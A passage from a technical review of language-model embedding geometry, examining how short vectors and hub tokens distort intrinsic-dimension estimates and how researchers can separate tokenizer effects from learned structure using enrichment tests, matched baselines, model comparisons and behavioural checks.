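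The next table shows the effect on one token whose vector has length 1. The two tokens most closely related to it also have vectors of length 1. The second row adds two vectors of length 0.1 to the vocabulary.

| Two nearest neighbours | Cosines with the token | r₁ | r₂ | ln(r₂/r₁) | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related tokens | 0.28 and 0.18 | 1.200 | 1.281 | 0.065 | 15 |
| Short vectors | 0.02 and 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |

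The estimate has risen from 15 to about 1,000, even though the vectors for the token and its relatives haven't changed. The effect is stronger for longer vectors, because doubling the length of the token's vector roughly halves the logarithm and so doubles the estimate.

Short vectors like these are hubs. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) call a point a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points. The average across all points is always ten. Hubs are common in high dimensions because the distances between points become so similar. When Nielsen and colleagues measured 10,000 distances between random vectors in 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. A point only slightly nearer the centre than the rest can then be the nearest neighbour of thousands of others.

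Nielsen and colleagues found hubs in the output matrices of all five models they examined. One hub in Llama 3 8B was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 other tokens. How often a hub appeared as a neighbour was unrelated to its frequency in text. They describe the hubs as "junk" tokens, which fits Pythia 6.9B, where the top hubs are line breaks followed by long runs of spaces. In OLMo 7B, the top hubs are word fragments such as "remn" and "glimp", from "remnant" and "glimpse".

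Three of Mistral 7B's top five hubs are ordinary Russian words, октября ("of October"), февраля ("of February") and сентября ("of September"). They look like junk too because the paper prints their Cyrillic letters as character codes.

### Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors

If short vectors cause high estimates, removing them should lower the estimates. Quemy removed the shortest 10% of the rows from the input tables of eleven models, so that they no longer counted as tokens or as neighbours. As controls, Quemy also removed a random 10%, the longest 10%, or the 10% farthest from the centroid. The table shows the k = 5 estimates for eight of the models. It omits the results for removing the farthest rows because they were almost the same as those for removing the longest.

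| Model | All rows | Without shortest 10% | Without random 10% | Without longest 10% | All rows scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 37 | 39 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 20 | 67 | 88 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
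| Qwen3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 804 | 1,004 | 34 |

In eight of the eleven models, including three smaller Pythia models not shown here, removing the shortest rows lowered the estimate by 41% to 90%. Removing other rows instead left it much the same or raised it. Gemma 4's rows all have the same length by design, so its estimate didn't change. In Qwen3.8-27B, the most distorted table, the shortest 10% of rows included the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others.

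Removing random rows raises the estimated intrinsic dimension slightly because some tokens lose their nearest neighbors. The effect is much larger in small samples. For Pythia-160M, TwoNN gives 14 on the full vocabulary but between 69 and 210 on five random samples of 1,000 tokens. Estimates from a sample and from a full vocabulary are therefore not comparable, whether or not the table has short vectors.

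Most of the distortion comes from far fewer than 10% of the rows. Removing the shortest 1% lowered the estimate from 27 to 11 in Pythia-160M and from 71 to 31 in GLM-4.7. When Quemy put back a random quarter of the removed rows, the estimate returned to 26 in Pythia-160M and rose to 78 in GLM-4.7. So few rows are enough because the k = 5 estimate uses only five neighbours, and once each token has five short vectors nearby, adding more makes little difference.

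Even the 27 padding rows in Pythia-160M's table of 50,304 rows can distort the estimate. It was 10 with the shortest 10% of rows removed, but 26 when the padding rows were kept and the rest of that 10% removed. Removing only the padding rows had no effect, because the other short rows distort the estimate just as much. An estimate can therefore depend on how far a developer rounded up the size of the table, which has nothing to do with language.

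Short vectors don't distort every set of points. In Quemy's artificial data, adding a cluster of short vectors did not change the estimate for a typical region. The artificial points filled only a few of the 768 dimensions, so most may have had neighbours closer than the origin. Distortion seems to require both short vectors and many tokens without close neighbours.

### Scaling all vectors to equal length

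A simpler remedy is to divide each row by its length before measuring distances, which keeps every token in the table. Neighbours then depend only on direction, so vectors no longer count as close just because they are short. In most models, this gave nearly the same estimate as removing the shortest 10%. When both results differ from the original estimate, Quemy takes this as a sign that short vectors have distorted it.

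GLM-4.7 is an exception, with a k = 5 estimate of 90 after scaling but 18 after removal. It has 485 rows less than 1% as long as the median row. Quemy explains that these rows share one direction, so scaling turns them into a tight cluster that supplies all five neighbours of the tokens around it. Quemy writes that this lowers the estimate, but the paper's tables show an increase from 71 to 90. An increase is consistent with the formula, since five neighbours at almost the same distance give ratios close to 1. Removing the shortest 10% of rows as well as scaling lowers the estimate to 17.

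The TwoNN estimate for the same scaled table is only 15. The two methods could disagree this much if many tokens have one related token that is closer to them than the cluster is. For example, if a token's nearest neighbour is at distance 0.9 and the next four, all from the cluster, are at 1.0, TwoNN gives 1/ln(1/0.9), or 9.5, while the k = 5 formula gives 4/ln(1/0.9), or 38.

Qwen3.8-27B differs in the other direction, with an estimate of 34 after scaling and 74 after removal. Removing 20% of the rows still leaves it at 62. Quemy has no explanation for this. Perhaps the remaining rows still vary in length, so the shortest of them become the new hubs.

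Scaling doesn't always remove hubs from output matrices. In Nielsen and colleagues' measurements, it reduced the number of hubs from 182 to 2 in OLMo, but Llama had 154 before scaling and 157 after. The count for Llama's largest hub did fall, from 75,630 to 9,633. Quemy tested only input tables, so the effect of these hubs on dimension estimates for output matrices is unknown.

### Does the dimension grow with the size of the model?

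Kataiwa and colleagues estimated the dimension of the input table in nine Pythia models, all trained on the same data. The estimate was 25 for the model with 410 million parameters and 122 for the one with 12 billion. Quemy reproduced six of their results and then removed the shortest 10% of the rows.

| Pythia model | Numbers per row | k = 5 estimate, all rows | Without shortest 10% | Rows less than half the median length |
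|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 10 | 281 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 | 278 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 | 279 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 | 278 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 | 379 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 | 634 |

Removing the short vectors eliminates most of the growth. The largest model's estimate is then 1.7 times that of the 160M model, compared with 4.5 times before. The corrected estimates are about 10 up to 2.8 billion parameters and rise to 15 and 17 for the two largest models, although Quemy describes them as flat. Scaling the rows to equal length gives the same 15 and 17, so unequal lengths can't easily explain the remaining increase.

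Quemy attributes the original growth to a deepening "norm tail", defined as the row length at the first percentile divided by the median length. This ratio is 46% in the 12B model, compared with 84% in the 160M and 2.8B models. It is a less useful warning sign in the smaller models, where the very short rows make up only about 0.6% of the table. They fall below the first percentile, so the ratio doesn't reflect their length, though they probably raise the estimate from 10 to about 30.

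Kataiwa and colleagues compare the estimated dimension with the number of coordinates and conclude that about 98% of the coordinates in the larger tables are redundant. The corrected estimates would raise this figure. But the other coordinates can still be needed even when the dimension is low. For example, a spiral staircase follows a one-dimensional curve, but describing where each step is takes three coordinates.

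To test whether the estimate is useful in practice, they also fine-tuned the embedding table of Pythia-410M with LoRA, which leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns a correction limited to a chosen number of independent directions, called its rank. Results were clearly worse at ranks below 25, the estimated dimension, and improved only slightly at higher ranks. If the table's dimension caused this, we would expect the threshold to be near 10, because the corrected estimate is 9.5. The match with 25 may be a coincidence, especially since a curved shape with few dimensions can extend in many independent directions.

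### What happens to the evidence against a manifold?

Short vectors can also distort the growth curves that Robinson and colleagues use to estimate local dimension, because they form a dense cluster that a growing ball takes in over a very small increase in radius. If the number of tokens in the ball rises from 10 to 200 while the radius grows by 1%, the slope is ln 20 / ln 1.01, or about 300.

When Quemy ran their code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, removing the shortest 10% of the rows changed the small-radius dimensions far more than it changed the number of rejections.

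| Result for GPT-2 | All rows | Without shortest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension at small radii | 507 | 41 |
| Tokens with a small-radius dimension above 300 | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension at larger radii | 46 | 57 |
| Tokens that fail the manifold test | 3 | 2 |

The original median is higher than the 389 that Robinson and colleagues reported because the tokens and the range of radii are different.

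A separate analysis with 20 neighbours per token confirms that the short rows raise the dimension of other tokens. Before the short rows were removed, 22% of GPT-2's tokens had a dimension above 300, and afterwards none did. The short rows had a median dimension of only 14, so deleting them doesn't by itself explain why the high values disappeared. The dimension fell for 93.5% of the remaining tokens. As the geometry predicts, the longest vectors were the most affected. Before the removal, 54% of the longest quarter were above 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter.

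The removal changes these values a lot, but the estimate for the whole GPT-2 table falls only from 15 to 13 because it is a harmonic mean, which very high values hardly affect. GPT-2's short rows are also not very short, with the first percentile of length at 75% of the median. Even so, a vector of length 0.75 is 1.25 from a perpendicular vector of length 1, which is closer than the 1.41 between two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

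The rerun undermines only one part of the evidence against a manifold, the wide variation in local dimension. For GPT-2 at small radii, the very high dimension estimates come from short vectors rather than from the shape of the region around each token.

The rerun doesn't change the other part, the list of tokens that fail the test. The number of failures is no higher than chance would produce, so we can't tell from this sample whether short vectors cause any of them.

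The rerun doesn't show that GPT-2's embeddings do form a manifold either, because a median dimension of 41 doesn't measure how much the dimension still differs between tokens. The rerun also doesn't explain the variation at larger radii or in the other three models that Robinson and colleagues tested.

Distortion from short vectors could also explain the large gap in dimension that Dey and colleagues found between GPT-2's number tokens and its other tokens. Many number tokens may have neighbours closer than the short vectors, in which case the short vectors would not distort their measurements. Repeating the comparison without the shortest vectors would show how much of the gap remains.

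### Which tokens have short vectors?

Some of the shortest rows are clearly untrained, such as padding rows and 128 rows in GLM-4.7 that contain only zeros. The shortest 10% of rows also includes many of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed with prompts. In GPT-2, 50 of the 97 confirmed tokens are in this group, about five times as many as expected by chance. All of the confirmed tokens in Pythia-6.9B are in it too, but this is weak evidence because Land and Bartolo picked those tokens for testing based on their short vectors.

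Most of the shortest 10% of rows may have received normal training. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, Quemy compared these rows with their random starting values and found that, on average, they had moved as far as the other rows. However, this group contains about 5,000 rows, and most of the distortion comes from the shortest 500 or fewer. The average doesn't show whether training also changed those few hundred.

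Short rows don't always belong to rare tokens. Quemy counted how often each token occurs in a collection of English Wikipedia articles and correlated that count with the length of the token's row.

| Model | Input and output embeddings | Rows less than half the median length | Correlation of length with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | 0 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | tied | 0 | −0.08 |
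| Gemma 4 | tied | 0 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | untied | 1,235 | −0.29 |
| GLM-4.7 | untied | 1,599 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | untied | 3,924 | +0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | untied | 1,208 | +0.50 |
| Pythia-12B | untied | 634 | +0.51 |

Short rows tend to belong to frequent tokens in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and to rare ones in Pythia, K3 and Qwen3.8. The correlation between row length and token frequency is particularly uncertain for Qwen3.8, because the Wikipedia articles contain only a quarter of its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues used a more varied sample of text and found a stronger correlation of 0.68 for Qwen3.8's input table. For its output matrix, the correlation was only 0.03.

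Bernas and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors, and use this to explain why the embeddings of frequent tokens vary less during training. But in Pythia, one of the model families they study, more frequent tokens generally have longer vectors. Their explanation might still apply to the most common tokens, since in some models vector length rises with frequency and then falls for those tokens.

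The negative correlation in GPT-2 is consistent with *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which finds that many of the longest rows in GPT-2's output matrix belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so this seems to conflict with the finding that about half of its confirmed under-trained tokens are among the shortest 10%. Both findings can be true if many of the longest rows and many of the shortest rows belong to rare tokens. A correlation would not reveal this, because it describes only the overall trend.

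None of the three tied models has a row less than half the median length. Quemy suggests that tying prevents very short rows because it updates every row at each step. Gemma 4 isn't evidence for this, since its rows have equal lengths by design, and the other two models are too few to show whether tying has this effect.

Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 training steps, almost all input rows in the untied version of OLMo-1B still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values. If an untied table like this one develops very short rows, it probably does so later in training.

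Quemy didn't sort the short rows by word position or script, so the experiments don't show that either property causes the hubs. Word-initial tokens or tokens in a particular script could be unusually common among the short rows, but checking this would require comparing their share of the short rows with their share of the full vocabulary.

Kataiwa and colleagues compared tokenizers directly, but only with two older methods for learning word vectors, Word2Vec and FastText. They trained vectors on news articles split with BPE, with SentencePiece or only at spaces. The estimated dimension was between 24.7 and 27.0 with Word2Vec, and between 10.7 and 12.0 with FastText, which also builds word vectors from smaller pieces of each word. The choice of tokenizer therefore mattered much less than the training method. The paper doesn't report vector lengths, so short vectors could have affected these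 estimates too.

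## How can a researcher separate tokenisation effects from learned structure?

The tokenizer determines which strings have a vector and how often each one occurs in training, so no single test can separate its influence from what the model has learned. Researchers can still narrow down the cause of an odd group of vectors by checking which tokens it contains, whether token frequency explains it, whether it differs from a suitable baseline, whether it appears in other models, and whether it affects what the model writes.

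### Labelling the tokens

Before looking at the outliers, the researcher should label every token in the vocabulary by position (word-initial or mid-word), script, length, frequency and whether it is a byte token. Anyone who picks the labels afterwards can easily find one that fits the outliers by chance.

Many tokens are ambiguous, so the labels need fixed rules. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering models towards particular languages, identifies Hindi tokens by how much of their text is in Devanagari. It leaves out neutral tokens and short fragments that several languages share. That makes sense for identifying a language, but here it could remove the tokens being studied. It is better to give ambiguous tokens their own label, including partial-character tokens whose bytes, such as E0, occur in several scripts.

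Frequencies should come from the model's training data, which is public for Pythia and OLMo. A token's ID is a poor substitute for its frequency because it reflects the data used to train the tokenizer.

### Does the group contain too many tokens of one kind?

A group is *enriched* for a label if the label is more common in it than in the whole vocabulary. Suppose K of the N tokens in a vocabulary have the label, and the group contains *n* tokens. A random group would contain *n*K/N labelled tokens on average, and the probability of at least *x* is

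P = Σ C(K, k) · C(N − K, *n* − k) / C(N, *n*), summed over k from *x* to *n*

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

In GPT-2's vocabulary, 33,135 of the 50,257 tokens (65.9%) begin with a space, so a random list of 68 tokens would contain 44.8 of them on average. The list published by Robinson and colleagues labels 45 tokens "Must start a word", and the count would have to be at least 52 to be significant at the 5% level. If their label corresponds to a leading space, GPT-2's flagged tokens begin words almost exactly as often as expected by chance.

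This test needs a cut-off between outliers and other tokens. *Token set enrichment analysis*, adapted from a method for studying genes, avoids the cut-off by ranking the whole vocabulary. Suppose ten tokens, ranked from the shortest vector to the longest, include three Hangul tokens in places 1, 2 and 4. The researcher goes down the list, adding 1/3 for each Hangul token and subtracting 1/7 for each other token. The sum peaks at 0.86 after the fourth token and ends at zero. Of the 120 ways to place three labels among ten tokens, only four give a peak at least that high, so the probability of such a peak by chance is 3.3%. With a real vocabulary, the researcher would shuffle the labels thousands of times instead of listing every arrangement.

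Enrichment doesn't identify a cause. Labels overlap, so a group enriched in Hangul tokens may also be enriched in rare or short tokens. Testing dozens of labels also requires a correction for the number of tests.

### Comparing tokens of similar frequency and length

Token frequency can look like an effect of script. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 Latin tokens and 1,000 Georgian ones, and a vector is "short" if it is less than half the typical length.

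| Occurrences in training | Latin tokens | Short | Georgian tokens | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Over 100,000 | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 410 (4.1%) | 1,000 | 166 (16.6%) |

Georgian tokens are four times as likely as Latin tokens to have short vectors, and an enrichment test would give a highly significant result. But within each frequency band, the rate is the same for both scripts, so the difference would disappear if the researcher compared each Georgian token with a Latin token from the same band.

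In this invented model, Georgian vectors are often short because most Georgian tokens are rare. The tokenizer may be partly responsible for that rarity, since a vocabulary with many Georgian tokens divides the same amount of Georgian text among more entries. Matching tokens on frequency removes this part of the tokenizer's influence along with that of the training data.

A researcher can also control for length, since longer tokens tend to be rarer and more specific. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020) compared newly coined words with older words of similar frequency and length, partly because words of similar frequency tend to form dense clusters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided Pythia's tokens into five frequency bands, kept only lower-case tokens and gave each band the same mix of lengths. It left the rarest and most common 1% of tokens out of these bands, which would be a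 mistake in a study of outliers.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes stronger use of matching to test whether the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix encode word meaning. For each of 35 broad categories, such as animals, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize the category's words and measured its balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. The median rose from 0.499 before Pythia was trained to 0.874 at the end of its training.

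To check whether simpler properties could explain this, they trained classifiers on frequency, length, row norm, spacing and token type alone. They also trained classifiers to recognize random sets of tokens with the same properties as each category, and repeated the test after shuffling the category labels among tokens with similar properties. By training step 1,000 of 143,000, all 35 categories scored above 95% of the results from both random comparisons. This is good evidence that the rows encode something about meaning that the tokens' frequency and form can't explain.

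Related spellings could have inflated the accuracy, because a classifier trained on "dog" may recognize "Dog" just from the similarity of their vectors. When He and colleagues kept all forms of each word together in either the training set or the test set, the final median was still 0.841.

He and colleagues could match on norm because they were asking about meaning. In a study of why some vectors are short, matching on norm would remove the effect itself. Matching can also fail if two properties almost always occur together. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that the vectors of function words such as "the" settle earlier in training than those of content words such as "cat". But function words are much more frequent, and the paper concludes that its analysis cannot determine whether word type or frequency is responsible.

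An experiment can separate properties that matching can't. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) replaced occurrences of words such as "cat" with invented words of different frequencies. All the replacements for one word appeared in the same kinds of context, so only frequency could explain consistent differences between their vectors. However, the researcher has to retrain the vectors.

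### Correcting the vectors

Some researchers try to remove unwanted influences from the vectors themselves. The simplest correction is to subtract the centroid from every row, which changes norms and cosine similarities but preserves the Euclidean distances between rows.

The effect of subtracting the centroid depends on the embedding table. When every vector is scaled to length 1, the average cosine between them equals the squared length of their centroid. *LLaCO* (2026) measured average cosines of 0.016 to 0.030 in the input tables of eight recent models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, so the centroids of the scaled vectors have lengths of 0.13 to 0.17. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, found an average cosine of 0.268 among a large set of GPT-2 tokens, which gives a length of 0.52. Subtracting the centroid therefore matters much more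 in GPT-2 than in those eight models. It also matters in the output matrices of Pythia and OLMo 2, where He and colleagues found a strong direction common to all rows.

The correction can hide a real difference. In the toy table from the first section, it lengthens the short vector for "zq" to 2.6, while the others range from 3.1 to 4.1, so "zq" no longer stands out.

Subtracting the average embedding can also create an apparent outlier group. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for Latin tokens and −1 for Cyrillic ones, and 90% of the tokens are Latin and the rest Cyrillic. The average is 0.8, so subtracting it leaves Latin tokens at 0.2 and Cyrillic tokens at −1.8. The Cyrillic vectors now look unusually long only because they are in the minority.

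Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, go further and also remove the *leading principal components*, the directions in which the vectors vary most. If *μ* is the centroid and *u*₁ to *u*_D are these directions, each vector *x* becomes

*x*′ = (*x* − *μ*) − Σ (*u*ᵢ · *x*) *u*ᵢ, summed over i from 1 to D

"All-but-the-Top" suggests removing about one leading direction per hundred coordinates. It reports that these directions largely reflect word frequency in Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors. Removing them improved the agreement between cosine similarities and human judgements by an average of 2.3% over seven tests. For GloVe, the score on a test of rare words rose from 46.4 to 52.0, but the score on another test fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but the drop suggests that the removed directions also contained some useful information.

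In a language model, the leading directions may separate scripts, as several do for Hangul in Qwen2.5-1.5B's output matrix. Each row of that matrix has 1,536 numbers, so Mu and Viswanath's rule would remove 15 directions, perhaps including some that separate Hangul. The Hangul cluster might then disappear from a plot, but removing the directions wouldn't show what caused it.

A more targeted correction subtracts a separate average for each script or language. In the earlier toy example with a large script difference, "dog" was (10, 0, 20) and its Russian translation, "собака", was (10, 0, −20). Subtracting each script's average moves both words to (5, −5, 0), so the translations coincide.

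This works because both scripts contain the same two meanings. If the only Cyrillic tokens were two words for dogs, both at (10, 0, −20), subtracting their average would move them to (0, 0, 0), erasing their meaning along with the effect of script. Real scripts can differ in content, as katakana and hiragana do in Japanese, so subtracting each script's average could remove a grammatical difference. The correction also makes the averages of all groups equal by construction, so citing their equality as evidence that script doesn't matter would be circular.

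### Keeping only whole words

A researcher can also leave out tokens that are hard to interpret. Korun studied clusters in the input tables of eleven models, keeping only whole-word tokens with a known frequency in English. This left 30,932 tokens in GPT-2, about 62% of the vocabulary, and 6,322 in ALBERT, a smaller model from Google.

With such a filter, word fragments can't dominate the clusters, and every remaining token has a frequency to match on. But the filter also removes most of the tokens that make people suspect a tokenizer effect, including fragments, bytes and words in other scripts, so a regular pattern among the remaining tokens doesn't show that the whole embedding table is regular. A filter based on a word list may also keep fragments that happen to be words, such as the "able" in "readable".

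The best precaution is to report results with and without the excluded tokens. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had counted the unusually long vectors of the markers at the beginning or end of a sequence. Removing these vectors raised the estimated dimensions, but the pattern across layers remained.

### Choosing a baseline

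A *null model* is a comparison in which the researcher has removed the structure in question but kept everything else as similar as possible. A random rotation of the embedding table sounds suitable, since it scrambles every coordinate. But for any rotation Q,

(Q*x*) · (Q*y*) = *x* · *y*

so all norms, distances and cosine similarities stay the same. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit, describes trying this baseline and getting identical results for the real and rotated tables. A rotation is useful only for testing claims about individual coordinates.

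Other baselines test different things:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a difference from it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | Size of the table | Some kind of structure |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | Centroid and amount of variation in every direction | Structure such as clusters or curved shapes |
| Each column shuffled separately | The values in each column | A relation between coordinates |
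| Shuffled labels | All vectors | A link between the label and the vectors |
| Labels shuffled within frequency bands | All vectors, and the link between label and frequency | A link that frequency doesn't explain |
| Vectors retrained on shuffled text | Word frequencies and training method | An effect of the contexts in which words occur |

Independent random numbers are a very weak baseline. In a random table with N rows and *d* columns, the variation in any direction should be at most about (1 + √(*d*/N))² times the average. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 151,936 rows and 896 columns, the limit is 1.16. In the real table, vauban finds 330 of 896 directions above this limit, but frequency, script or meaning could each produce this result.

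Clustering needs a baseline too. K-means assigns each token to the nearest cluster centre, so even random vectors would tend to be more similar to their own centre than to the others. Korun used k-means with 40 centres, found this pattern in all eleven models, and takes it as evidence that the clusters are real. Running the same procedure on random vectors would show how much of the similarity is due to the method.

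Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, compared several of these baselines using Word2Vec and GloVe vectors scaled to length 1. The table shows local dimension, estimated from the 20 nearest neighbours in samples of 2,000 words. Skip-gram is a Word2Vec training method.

| Vectors | Estimated dimension | Random vectors with the same mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|
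| GloVe, published version | 25.9 | 60.6 |
| Word2Vec, published version | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Skip-gram, trained on Wikipedia | 27.2 | 61.0 |
| Skip-gram, trained on shuffled Wikipedia | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| GloVe, trained on Wikipedia | 32.1 | 53.7 |
| GloVe, trained on shuffled Wikipedia | 42.2 | 38.2 |

The real vectors have a much lower local dimension than random vectors with the same covariance. After training on shuffled text, most or all of this difference disappears. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency, so the low local dimension must depend mainly on which words occur together. But two estimates of dimension over larger distances are still well below the random baseline after shuffling, so word frequency and the training method are enough to explain most or all of that difference.

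Hubs can also appear when the training text is meaningless. In a network that linked each word to its nearest neighbours, the largest hub had about 900 links when the skip-gram vectors came from shuffled text, compared with 74 for the original text. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) also found that vectors from shuffled text group by frequency, and that common words have high cosine similarities.

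Shuffling tokens only within each document, a variation on this experiment, could help explain why scripts cluster. It would destroy grammar and most local context but keep Korean tokens in Korean documents. If a language model trained on this text still formed a Hangul cluster, the tokens' appearance in the same documents would be enough to explain it. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffles only the prompt, to study a trained model's later layers. That method can't test this explanation because it leaves the embedding table unchanged.

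### Comparing models

If an oddity appears in several models, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compares models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens in a set of 20,000, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and for Llama 3's output matrices, but low for Gemma 2 and for the separate input tables of the larger Llama 3 models.

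The models in each family share a tokenizer and, the researchers assume, much of their training data. The models therefore have the same word-initial tokens, the same byte tokens and largely the same rare tokens left over from merging. If these tokens form an odd group in one model, they will probably do so in the others, so agreement within a family can't rule out a tokenizer effect.

Disagreement between two models is more informative, because a shared tokenizer can't by itself explain it. But the result depends on how the researcher measures agreement. In Llama 3's input tables, most cosines are close to zero, so small random differences could lower the correlation even if every token had the same close neighbours in both models. The same paper does find similar local structure in these tables.

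Existing models with different tokenizers usually also differ in training data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *TokSuite* by training 14 models with the same design and mixture of text but different tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. A string that is a token in several vocabularies starts with the same random vector in each model, so later differences can't come from different starting values.

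| Models compared | The oddity appears in both | The oddity appears in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokenizer, different training | The tokenizer, the data or the language could explain it | The tokenizer alone can't explain it |
| Different tokenizers, same training | The cause is something the models share, possibly a feature of both tokenizers | The choice of tokenizer matters |

Altıntaş and colleagues compared the models' answers, not their embeddings, but they released the models, so others could look for outliers in those models' embeddings. The comparison would be limited because every model read about 100 billion tokens, which is 100 GB of text for the model that reads single bytes but 471 GB for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The training text was also in English, Italian, Turkish, Chinese and Farsi, so each script other than Latin occurs in only one language. Separating script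 from language would still require an experiment like the Serbian one.

The tokenizers also differ in several ways, such as vocabulary size and how they split numbers. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer coped best with misspellings and other changes to the text, losing 17% of its accuracy on average, compared with 22% to 27% for the others. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is because TokenMonster represents a word more consistently, for instance by not using separate tokens for "hello" and " hello". Their comparison can't confirm this because of the other differences between the tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses the same models and reaches the conclusion in its title. To isolate one feature, a researcher has to change only that feature and retrain, as Land and Meister did with their boundary markers.

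### Testing behaviour

Even if a token's embedding is a real outlier, that may not affect what the model writes. vauban reports a test of this in the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model received three prompts to repeat or spell a token, and the test measured the entropy of its predictions, or how widely it spread probability over possible tokens. A token failed if the entropy was far above the normal range for all three prompts.

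Among the 2,000 tokens with the shortest vectors, 0.3% failed in each model. Among 2,000 random tokens, 0.3% failed in the smaller model and 0.6% in the larger. These figures don't support the documentation's claim that tokens with short vectors fail more often. Both models also have tied embeddings, in which a short vector is a poor sign of under-training. The models failed on different kinds of token despite sharing a tokenizer, so the vocabulary alone can't explain the failures.

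A behavioural test also needs matched tokens. If rare Georgian tokens fail more often than common English ones, the comparison has the same problem as the invented example. Jang and colleagues avoided this by giving models the same text split into different tokens.

A model can also contain structure that its answers don't yet show. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it preferred "are" to "is". By step 512 of training, a simple classifier could identify the correct form from the model's final hidden state almost perfectly, but the model was still guessing. A researcher therefore can't conclude from a model's answers alone that it lacks information or that its embeddings are normal.

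The most direct test is to change the odd property. If a token's input embedding is unusually short, a researcher could scale it to the typical length without changing its direction, then rerun the same prompts. If the model's answers stay the same, the embedding's length probably doesn't matter for those prompts. If they improve, the researcher should make the same change to ordinary tokens to see whether the improvement is specific to the outlier.
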